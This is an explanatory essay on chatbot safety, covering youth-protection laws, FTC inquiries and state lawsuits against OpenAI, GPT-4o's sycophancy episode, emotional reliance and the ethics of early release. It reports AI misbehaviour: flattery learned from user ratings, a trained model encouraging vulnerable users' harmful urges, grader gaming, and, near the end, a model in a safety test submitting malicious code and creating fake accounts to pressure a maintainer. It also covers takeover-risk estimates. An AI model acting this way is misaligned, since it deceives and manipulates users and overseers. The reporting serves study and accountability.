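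New York's second law bans a dozen "unsafe" features for under-18s. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that penalties could include shutting a chatbot down. LaCasse reports in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that providers will have to check ages, offer at least one method that doesn't need government ID, and delete the age data afterwards. While the bill was before the governor, a state business group objected that its broad definition of a chatbot would effectively bar minors from useful tools, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

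### Federal inquiries and state lawsuits

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI's maker, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how they test for and monitor harm to children and how they make money from user engagement. The FTC used a power that lets it conduct studies with no specific law-enforcement purpose, so the orders didn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

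The FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 as part of an investigation into possible consumer-protection violations, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The subpoenas arose largely from incidents in which AI systems acted against their developers' wishes, and they concern vulnerable users only indirectly. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", Stanciuc (2026) reports in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*.

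Some states have gone further and sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, eight more states on 14 October, and Oregon on 17 November. The October suits allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable and to imitate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more. They also allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and sometimes encourages people to hurt themselves or others. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and changes to the product, and that some also want limits on self-improving AI.

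The states' suits may be easier to win than the families' because they rest mainly on consumer-protection law. A state can argue that OpenAI misled parents by calling ChatGPT safe, and usually doesn't have to prove that the chatbot caused a particular death. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, told OPB that no specific incident in the state had led to the suit, which seeks at least $2.035 billion. The same approach worked against Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over claims that it had harmed young people.

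Nine states sued within five weeks, but Bernard and Hendrix note that the eight October suits share lawyers and long identical passages, so the nine suits do not amount to nine separate findings. They are better evidence of political concern than of how often ChatGPT does harm.

OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many rivals lack, and that no system can be perfect. It said it wanted policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). Grok did much worse in Liao and colleagues' test, which supports OpenAI's point about its rivals but doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI told parents its product was safer than it was.

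### What the safeguards cost users

To detect a crisis, a company has to scan everyone's conversations, including those of people writing a novel or worrying about a friend. ChatGPT also estimates users' ages, and an adult it mistakes for a minor must send a selfie to a third party or accept a version designed for a 15-year-old.

Alerts to parents can save a life, but they can also expose a child to a parent they fear. A gay teenager with hostile parents, or one whose distress comes from abuse at home, may have good reason to confide in a machine first. If teenagers expect ChatGPT to report them, some will tell it less, and the system will miss more of those at risk. The same concern supports OpenAI's decision not to send the police to suicidal users, since a visit from an armed officer can make a crisis worse. But this also means OpenAI may know of an imminent danger and only recommend a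 helpline.

Adults also have a claim to make their own choices, including ones that others consider unhealthy. Some people prefer an affectionate chatbot, know what it is, and function well. A sudden change of model or tone takes away something they value to protect someone else. Replika's users described that loss in 2023. Teenagers lost something similar when Character.AI ended their open-ended chats. Some were presumably lonely enough to feel it badly, though the company reduced their permitted time in stages over about a month. Some may have moved to apps with fewer protections.

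Reminding users to take breaks or training models to reply better burdens almost nobody, so weak evidence of benefit is enough to justify either. Identity checks, parental alerts and bans burden people much more, so companies and legislators should have to show that these measures work.

### Has anyone shown fewer injuries?

No published study appears to show that any of these measures has reduced suicides, suicide attempts, psychotic episodes or hospital admissions. OpenAI's scores, the clinicians' ratings and the outside tests all measure what a chatbot writes. Better replies should help, other things being equal, but the benefit can depend on what the user does next, such as whether they call a suggested helpline.

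The new laws won't supply the missing evidence. From July 2027, operators in California must report how many times they referred users to crisis services. A rising count could mean more distress, better detection or more users. Operators must also measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out that the law doesn't specify the methods.

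Comparing states before and after their laws take effect would be difficult too. Suppose a state normally has 100 teenage suicides a year and its new law prevents five of them. Chance alone changes the total by about ten from year to year, so researchers could not detect the five prevented deaths in a single year's figures, even if nothing else changed.

Companies could learn more from what happens soon after a safeguard acts. Crisis lines could count the callers referred by ChatGPT and, with their consent, ask how they are a month later. OpenAI could ask parents who received an alert whether it was accurate and whether it led to treatment or to a fight. Giving a new safeguard to a random half of users first would show whether it made people more likely to seek help. These methods would measure what people do, which is more direct evidence of harm than a score for the chatbot's reply, though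 they wouldn't count deaths directly.

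## How long did it take to notice and correct the failures?

Most of the safeguards that companies added in 2025 dealt with problems that people had already described, sometimes years before. The table gives dates for three of these problems. Its last column shows the time from the first published warning to the first repair. This is a strict standard for developers, because researchers publish many warnings and some of the problems they describe never occur.

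| Failure | First published warning | First known harm | OpenAI's public admission | First repair | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 2021 | Spring 2025: users' reported delusions | April 2025 | April 2025, partial | Over 3 years |
| Emotional reliance | August 2024 | About 2020: distressed Replika users | August 2024, as a risk | October 2025 | 14 months |
| Weaker safeguards in long conversations | February 2023 | April 2025: Adam Raine's death (alleged) | August 2025 | October 2025, partial | 32 months |

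### What researchers knew about sycophancy by 2023

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested that models trained on human approval might learn to please people at the expense of the truth. Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested the idea in 2022 by having a user state a view and then ask for the model's opinion. Larger models echoed the user more, and RLHF didn't reduce this and sometimes increased it, according to *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023).

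Wei's team, at Google DeepMind, found the same sycophancy in Google's models. Some that correctly rejected the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446 accepted it when a self-described mathematics professor endorsed it. Extra training on simple made-up examples helped a little. After 90 minutes of it, one mid-sized model was 10% less likely to match the user's opinion. But the team also reported in a footnote that ChatGPT and Bard had shown no significant sycophancy in preliminary experiments, so in August 2023 OpenAI had some reason to consider the problem minor.

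That reason no longer held by October 2023, when *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al.) reported sycophancy in five assistants, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. When a user questioned its answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A user who tentatively suggested a wrong answer could cut a model's accuracy by up to 27%, though GPT-4 was affected least.

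Sharma and colleagues also analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Agreement with the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points, but training applies this small effect repeatedly.

RLHF is probably only one cause of sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) notes that Perez found it even in models that had only been pretrained, though another researcher couldn't reproduce this with OpenAI's models.

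### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

By April 2025 OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness. For the next one it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that this and other changes, including ones to memory, probably weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

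Some invented numbers show how that can happen. A frank answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering one gets 6 and 9. If user ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer wins 7.4 to 6.6. If they make up half, the flattering answer wins 7.5 to 6.5. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody at the company asked for the change and the frank answer still scores higher on the main signal.

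Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. They report that engineers made many candidate versions of ChatGPT and tested a handful on some users. One, which staff called HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back the next day. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and said it felt off because it praised the user and prolonged the conversation too much.

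OpenAI says its testers mostly worried about tone and style, and that none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy. But three employees told the *Times* that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process, though its published rules for ChatGPT discouraged the behaviour and Anthropic had built such a test in 2022. The company gave more weight to good numbers than to a few people's unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

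The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once about absurd flattery. One jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began rolling the model back fully to an earlier version, which took about a day.

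Five days is fast, but it is less impressive when measured in conversations, the unit that matters in Christiano's account of low stakes. Altman had said two weeks earlier that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If half of them had one conversation each with HH, the fault lasted for 250 million conversations. A trial with 10,000 conversations a day would take 68 years to reach that number.

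The repair was also incomplete. OpenAI said the restored version gave "more balanced responses", but it was one of the last couple of updates that Altman had complained were too sycophantic. OpenAI had released it in late March and kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding. That month, Altman and other leaders had received odd emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe.

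Adam Raine died two weeks before HH came out, so HH played no part in his death. The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. Those reports suggest that HH, which was widely mocked, may have mattered less than the less conspicuous version used before and after it, though they don't establish what caused the crises. GPT-4o remained the default until August, when GPT-5, which was less validating, replaced it. The correction took 22 months, counted from Sharma's tests of OpenAI's models to that replacement.

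### Emotional reliance: a warning from 2020

OpenAI's staff had argued about emotional reliance long before the company published anything on it. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, told the *Times* that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". In 2020 Replika ran on OpenAI's language model, and some of its users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression or suicidal thoughts. Krueger tested how the model handled questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. Some colleagues replied that adults should be free to use such an app. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

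In August 2024 OpenAI publicly raised the subject of emotional reliance in its safety report on GPT-4o. Early testers had used phrases such as "This is our last day together" with the model. The report called these instances benign but called for research into the effects over longer periods. OpenAI studied them that autumn in the trial with MIT, but it added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models only in October 2025. The version of GPT-5 that the public had been using since August gave acceptable answers in only about half of the new test's difficult cases.

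OpenAI could probably have written such a test much sooner. By March 2025 it had already used classifiers to search millions of conversations for signs of attachment.

### Long conversations: a warning from Bing

In February 2023, Microsoft connected Bing Chat's strange behaviour with long sessions. Its blunt remedy, a cap of five exchanges a session, caused most users little inconvenience. Microsoft found that the vast majority got their answer within five exchanges and that only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 messages or more.

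That July, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) gave a reason to expect the problem elsewhere. A person can compare two short answers in a minute, but comparing two 200-message conversations might take an hour. Because budgets are limited, companies collect few long examples, so RLHF works less well in long conversations.

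In August 2025, two and a half years after Microsoft's post, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken over a long conversation. The failures differed, since Bing became hostile and ChatGPT became too compliant. But Bing ran on OpenAI's technology, its behaviour prompted a discussion inside OpenAI, and anyone who knew about it had good reason to test long conversations.

OpenAI added tests of this kind in October 2025. That month, Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist whose team compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o, praised much of GPT-5's advice but said it couldn't detect harmful patterns over a longer conversation. In 2026 OpenAI began giving models short summaries of safety-relevant context and reported that safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. An improvement that large means many responses had still been unsafe before the change.

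### Why user feedback hid the harm

OpenAI had more data on its users than almost any company in history, and before the April launch those data pointed the wrong way.

People tend to reward agreement. Someone who asks whether his business plan is brilliant is more likely to press thumbs-up if the answer is yes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes how the reward model picks up a rule of thumb that agreement is good, which further training exaggerates. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. According to *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, and some staff warned against overusing the data. But people liked the results, and To Vima's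 *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved* reports that staff credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users.

Heavy use can also hide a failure because it looks like success. OpenAI told the *Times* that it pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. That is usually true, but a chart of daily users counts a satisfied programmer the same as a man who talks to ChatGPT for six hours every night because he thinks he has broken the internet's encryption.

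Users who are harmed may send no signal. Suppose an update goes to 100,000 test users and seriously harms ten of them. Even if all ten press thumbs-down, the approval rate falls by a hundredth of a percentage point, which a slight improvement for everyone else would easily hide. Several of the ten might instead press thumbs-up because they enjoy the conversations that are harming them, and their families have no way to rate those conversations. OpenAI's investigators could have looked for such cases directly, but in early 2025 they were searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for psychological distress.

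Five months before HH, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) showed that training on user feedback could teach a model to encourage some users' harmful urges. The experiment trained a small Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told an AI therapist about urges such as returning to drugs. Most rated good advice highly, but some gave high ratings when the model encouraged the urge. Even when only 2% of users were of this second kind, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice.

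The trained models often scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Filtering out bad conversations with another model helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. The experiment shows that training can make a model worse for the people most at risk even when its average behavior looks fine. The simulated users were cruder than real ones, since their descriptions made it fairly obvious that they were gullible, so the results don't establish that ChatGPT singled anyone out.

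The early-release argument assumes that developers can see a failure and score it as one, but the scoring itself contributed to sycophancy. The April update retrained ChatGPT on user feedback and made it more flattering. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people come to regret, but it won't help when someone remains happy with a delusion.

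### Had sycophancy gone away by 2026?

Commercial pressure continued after the release of a safer version of ChatGPT. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the new version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

On simple tests, sycophancy had almost disappeared. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports rates at or near 0% for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and suggests that the tests had become too easy. Models did much worse on longer tests. In *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a language model played a user who argued, pleaded or mentioned his own expertise over five messages. Eight leading models gave way to unjustified pressure or flattered the user in 26% (Grok 4.6) to 64% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) of 390 scenarios. GPT-6 Astra did so in 27%.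 Of the failures that the automated judge cited, 94% came after the model's first reply, so single-question tests miss them.

These rates overstate how often models flatter people in ordinary use, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and preferred the one that had made another model fail. Only about a third of the failures were severe. The more useful finding may be how easily the rates changed. An instruction to put accuracy first cut GPT-6 Astra's failures from 27% to 3%, but made it more likely to ignore or misrepresent users' feelings. A more careful instruction cut them to 8% without making it colder, though the researchers had tuned that instruction to their test, so it may work less well elsewhere.

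Progress between model generations has been uneven. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Google's Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, so the newest of the three scored about the same as the oldest. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), Conlon and Schwardmann compared 54 models from eight companies and found no clear trend over time.

Conlon and Schwardmann also have the best evidence that sycophancy often does little damage. They asked 1,500 people to make decisions, such as how to invest or share money, some of them after talking to an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's initial inclination. Even so, talking to it moved people away from that inclination on average, and made them more accurate on questions with a right answer. A more sycophantic version lost most of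 this benefit, and people enjoyed it less.

That last result seems to conflict with OpenAI's test of HH. Perhaps people like flattery only in small amounts, which would also explain why test users liked HH and others mocked it within days. The experiment is reassuring about ordinary advice, but we can't infer much from its short chats about investments about somebody who has been discussing a conspiracy with ChatGPT for three months.

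### Would a smaller release have taught the same lessons?

OpenAI says in its defence that some problems appear only in real use, and the April episode partly supports this. The company's tests looked good, and public complaints exposed the fault within two days. OpenAI also says that people had only recently begun to use ChatGPT so much for deeply personal advice. A trial in 2022 might well have missed this use, since people may confide in a chatbot partly because everybody they know uses one.

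But most of the basic lessons could be learned without a mass release. Anthropic had measured sycophancy in its models, and Replika had shown that lonely people can come to depend on a chatbot. OpenAI's testers noticed signs of attachment to GPT-4o before the public had its new voice mode. Microsoft discovered the problems with long conversations during a limited preview, and OpenAI's staff disliked HH, an update to GPT-4o, before it went to everyone.

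Measuring how common the problems were required real users, but not hundreds of millions of them. If 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, as OpenAI estimates, a trial with 100,000 users would include about 70 such users each week. That is enough to estimate the rate to within about a quarter of its true value, and few enough for clinicians to read every flagged conversation and discard the false alarms. The trial would have to run for many months, because attachment and delusions take time to develop. It still couldn't measure rare outcomes such as death, which mass release hasn't measured either.

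A small release isn't enough if the company measures the wrong thing. OpenAI tried HH on a small number of users, but the results were misleading because the trial measured what users liked and how often they returned. Mass release had the same weakness. OpenAI still had no sycophancy test when it launched HH, despite nearly two and a half years of mass release and an enormous number of conversations in which to look for the problem.

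In May 2025 OpenAI said it would sometimes add an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try an update and give direct feedback. Volunteers may be less vulnerable than the people most at risk, so someone would still need to read conversations, with permission, to look for problems that nobody reports.

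## Does the absence of a catastrophe justify the everyday harm?

Even if a smaller trial might have taught OpenAI most of what it learned, someone could still defend the 2022 release. They could argue that people were eventually going to rely on machines that flatter them and make things up, and that it was better to discover this with a chatbot that writes bad diet plans than with a system that runs power grids or designs viruses. On this view, the chance to practice on a less dangerous system justifies everyday harm, meaning injury to particular people that doesn't threaten humanity as a whole. Even several hundred deaths could be justified if that practice made the death of everyone less likely.

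Other technologies offer some support for early release. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher argues that people met weaker cars and guns first and learned from harms they could manage. He worries that society would lose such warnings if AI made five years of progress in one. But harms that a society can manage can still kill many people. American carmakers had been selling cars for over sixty years before federal law required seat belts in new ones, in 1968, when more than 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads.

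The lack of a catastrophe so far does little to justify the everyday harm of the early release. The models of 2022 were too weak to cause one, so there would also have been none by 2025 if ChatGPT had come out a year later. The harm is justified only if the early release made a future catastrophe less likely.

### How much would the risk have to fall?

For the early release to have made later AI less dangerous overall, the lessons from chatbots must apply to much more powerful systems, developers and governments must use those lessons, and the release must not have sped up AI development so much that it cancelled the gain.

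A tiny reduction in the chance of everyone's death could offset the deaths from bad replies, which the rough estimates put at 62 a year in the middle case and 6,240 in the highest. With 8 billion people alive, cutting the chance of everyone's death by 1 in 130 million would save about 62 lives on average, and cutting it by 1 in 1.3 million would save about 6,240. If the release taught anyone anything useful about controlling powerful AI, it would easily have reduced the risk by more than that.

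If a small reduction in the risk of catastrophe could justify the everyday harm, an equally small increase would make that justification fail. The calculation depends almost entirely on whether the release raised or lowered that risk, and hardly at all on the number of everyday victims. Nobody can measure the risk to within one part in a hundred, let alone one in a million.

Sven Ove Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that people almost never make decisions with known probabilities. Treating an expert's estimate as a known probability is a simplification, because experts make mistakes. Catastrophic risks still deserve attention, but this uncertainty is a reason to be suspicious when someone weighs a guess about a product's distant benefits against injuries that have already happened, particularly if that person sells the product.

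### Critics who fear the same catastrophe

Some sharp critics of OpenAI's February 2023 plan agree that the main danger is a far more powerful future system. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander (2023) compared the plan to an oil company's promise to take care once climate change becomes a real threat. He accepted that GPT-3 hadn't hurt anyone and that GPT-4 probably wouldn't. He objected that harmless chatbots still "burn timeline", because each advance brings dangerous AI closer and leaves researchers less time to learn to control it. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had moved their predicted date for superintelligence from 2043 to 2031, though Alexander thought they had overreacted.

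He also noticed that OpenAI's argument for gradual release doesn't support releasing models quickly. A company that believed the argument would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned all they could before releasing the next. Instead, OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch Bing Chat in February, and had GPT-4 on the way.

Waiting for society to adapt fully could delay a launch indefinitely, but a company could follow a milder rule, such as not launching a model until it has a test for each serious failure of the previous one. Under that rule, OpenAI would have needed a sycophancy test before it launched GPT-4o in May 2024, but its launch process still had none a year later.

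Alexander tried to construct better arguments for speed than the ones OpenAI had published:

- **The race.** Researchers learn more from strong models than from weak ones. A careful company should therefore stay ahead now and use its lead to slow down just before AI becomes dangerous.
- **Computing power.** If researchers find the easy improvements in algorithms early, later progress will depend on buying more computers, which is slow and hard to hide.
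- **The fire alarm.** If a frightening accident happens years before the real danger, governments have time to respond.

All three give up time now in the hope of gaining more later. Alexander doubted that this would work, since competitors kept catching up within months and the researchers he knew already had plenty to study. He also noted that the companies would have to start behaving responsibly just when their products were most valuable. He was right about competitors catching up, since several companies had strong models by 2024.

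Early release has worked as a warning, but mostly about dangers other than catastrophe. The deaths of teenagers led to parental controls, age checks and laws on companion chatbots. These may prevent more such deaths, but they do little to prepare anyone for a system that escapes human control. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the claims in the states' October 2026 lawsuits resemble those that Meta had just settled over social media.

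Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, had commented on a draft of the plan that Altman sent him. Soares didn't think releasing weak systems would help with a problem that people get only one chance to solve. He expected sharp changes in what AI could do, even if companies released it gradually. He suggested developers could learn a great deal by studying how their models work inside, and thought researchers would have many years of such work to catch up on if progress paused. OpenAI also promised to change course if the balance of harms shifted, but Soares found this promise too vague to understand.

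His objection is strongest if AI changes abruptly. If progress stays smooth, each model is a reasonable guide to the next, as OpenAI argues. Mowshowitz, who takes a position between the two, supports iterative deployment for now, but only if developers use it partly to work out when to stop. He fears that safety methods will stop working around when failures become much more dangerous, so the lessons from earlier models would no longer apply just when people needed them. He also regards OpenAI's strategy as mainly a business decision that currently happens to be good for safety.

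### "Low stakes for who?"

Matthew Raine's question to the Senate in September 2025 doesn't depend on any forecast. He told senators that Altman made his TED remark about relatively low stakes on the day Adam died. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* (2025) also dates the death to 11 April.

The coincidence isn't evidence that ChatGPT caused the death, and Raine's point would be just as strong if the talk had been a week earlier. The stakes were low compared with those of a future system that might endanger everyone, but they could hardly have been higher for the Raines. The dispute is over whether that comparison gives a company the right to expose a family to such a risk.

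Chris Anderson put a version of this to Altman in the same interview, asking whether he would press a button that would probably give his baby son an unbelievable life but carried a 10% chance of destroying him. Altman said he wouldn't, and that he didn't feel he was doing this with his work, according to The Singju Post. Those answers aren't necessarily inconsistent, because 10% is a huge risk and any one user's risk from ChatGPT is tiny, but in both cases somebody else decides which risks a child will face.

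**Consent.** *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide* reports that OpenAI's November 2025 court filing cited terms under which people use ChatGPT "at your sole risk". Such consent is a reasonable justification when an adult asks for a recipe, but a much weaker one for a 16-year-old, or for dangers that OpenAI hadn't publicly described when people signed up, such as emotional reliance. It can't justify harm to third parties, such as the killing of Suzanne Adams, which her estate blames partly on what ChatGPT told her son.

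Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, distinguishes between risks that individuals mostly choose, such as eating saturated fat, and risks that society tends to impose on them, such as living near a gas facility. The risk from talking to ChatGPT seems mostly chosen, but the risk from a race between AI companies is clearly imposed, since nobody can avoid it by not using a chatbot.

*Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports that the Raines' lawyers say they will prove OpenAI rushed its chatbot to market to make billions. OpenAI wasn't the only one to benefit, since most users also got something they wanted. But the benefit that matters to the argument for early release is knowledge that makes later systems safer. Everyone shares that benefit, while the harm involved in gaining the knowledge falls on a few people, many of them young or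 already ill.

In its court defence, OpenAI also described Adam's use of ChatGPT as misuse. It may have good legal grounds for this, and a legal defence need not reflect the company's ethical views. Still, it is awkward for OpenAI to treat failures as lessons for the world while telling Adam's family that he was at fault.

### Could OpenAI justify the risk to each person?

Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, starts from a right not to be exposed by others to the risk of serious harm. Without limits, that right would forbid driving, so he balances it against other people's right to act. Simply adding up benefits and harms would allow enough small conveniences to outweigh a death.

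Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, reject that sort of addition. They ask whether someone could justify an action to each person it affects. In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician is trapped and getting painful electric shocks while a station broadcasts a football match. Scanlon thinks the station should interrupt the broadcast to free the technician, however many millions are watching.

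Contractualists disagree about when to apply this test. *Ex ante* contractualists compare what each person could expect beforehand. In the middle estimate of 62 deaths a year among 800 million users, the average user's yearly risk of death is 1 in 13 million. Even in the highest estimate it is about 1 in 130,000, far below an American's yearly risk of roughly 1 in 8,000 of dying on the road. Nearly everyone would accept that risk for a useful assistant.

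Contractualists who take the *ex post* view compare what actually happened to each person, and no amount of help with homework matches the loss of a life. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) defends this view as a live option but admits that it seems to prohibit many worthwhile activities. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that the *ex ante* view has difficulty accounting for compensation to victims.

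The *ex ante* case for ChatGPT is also weaker than it looks from the averages, because people don't face equal risks. If all the deaths occurred among the same 1.2 million people who show signs of suicidal planning, their yearly risk would be about 1 in 19,000 in the middle estimate and 1 in 190 in the highest. Someone in that group could reasonably object to the release unless ChatGPT also protects people like them, and nobody has measured whether it does on balance.

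When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, the people it would harm were statistical victims, meaning that nobody could have named them. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will pay far more to save a known individual than to prevent an equally certain death among strangers. Some philosophers consider this preference a bias. A company that ignored statistical victims would never improve its safety tests.

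But the company running a chat assistant can identify individual users who may be harmed. Raine told senators that OpenAI knows who these people are because it flags their messages, and his family alleges that it flagged many of Adam's. Most flags may be false alarms, but once a company has repeatedly flagged an account, it is making a decision about one person. The argument for early release can justify a small risk to unknown users, but it can't excuse doing too little for a user the company has already identified.

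If society benefits from what developers learn, it could pay the people who are hurt. The United States has done this for vaccines since the 1980s. A small tax on each dose finances a fund that pays injured people without requiring them to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. No such fund covers chatbots, so the families have to sue.

### What would a staged release have cost?

Medicine has a long-established way of testing products on people before the dangers are fully known. In the United States, researchers usually give a new drug to 20 to 100 people, then to a few hundred, and then to 300 to 3,000. Participants give informed consent, researchers track what happens to them, and many large trials have an independent board that can recommend stopping early. Regulators don't require proof that the drug is harmless. Raine asked for more than regulators ask of drugmakers when he told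 senators that OpenAI must guarantee ChatGPT's safety or withdraw GPT-4o.

Drug trials are too small to find rare harms. If 3,000 people take a drug and none has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. Regulators therefore keep monitoring drugs after approval and require manufacturers to report serious reactions, but chat assistants had no equivalent system of monitoring and reporting in 2022.

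A drug stays the same after approval, but OpenAI changed GPT-4o's personality five times in its first year. Requiring a two-year trial for every update would delay fixes for known faults. A workable approval process might release a new assistant to 10,000 people, then a million, then everyone, with stated conditions for each step and a quicker check for small updates.

Delaying the release would have deprived people of benefits. The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would need to be paid to give up generative AI for a month, and estimated that generative AI was worth about $97 billion to Americans in 2024. If a staged release had delayed everyone's use by six months, Americans might have lost roughly $48 billion of that. US government agencies value preventing one death at around $13 million, so by their method that loss would be equivalent to about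 3,700 deaths. This is far more than the middle estimate of 62 deaths a year, and about three-fifths of the highest estimate.

This probably overstates the cost, because people could have used search engines or a competitor's assistant, and ChatGPT had far fewer users in its first months. Even so, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis might well favour the fast release. The case for a staged release depends more on giving extra weight to the people who could lose the most and on avoiding a race. Scanlon's trapped technician is relevant because most of that $48 billion consists of modest conveniences for millions of people.

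### Christiano's warning

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He put the odds at roughly even if development continues as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). In an interview a few days later, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%. Many researchers would give much lower figures, but Christiano helped to invent RLHF and defended the research behind it.

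Christiano's concern is closely related to what went wrong with ChatGPT. Field (2026) explains in *'Sock puppets'* that training rewards models for scoring well, which isn't the same as helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project and, when its maintainer resisted, created fake accounts to pressure them.

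A chatbot that flatters users to win a thumbs-up and an agent that invents supporters to get its code accepted both get approval they don't deserve. This partly supports the argument for early release, because a weak system showed a failure that later appeared in a stronger one. But researchers had predicted this failure in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and four years of public use haven't produced a reliable fix. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks that better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He wants the laboratories to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft.

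In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic considers most current models fairly well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. If he is right, even completely fixing today's assistants would be limited evidence that developers can control later models.

Developers might know even less if they had kept their models private, though nobody can test this. But a government institute's test, not public use, revealed the incident that Christiano described. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though its answers to separate questions often described such an attack as harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but their output more often stated that they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much of the improvement would last outside a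 test.
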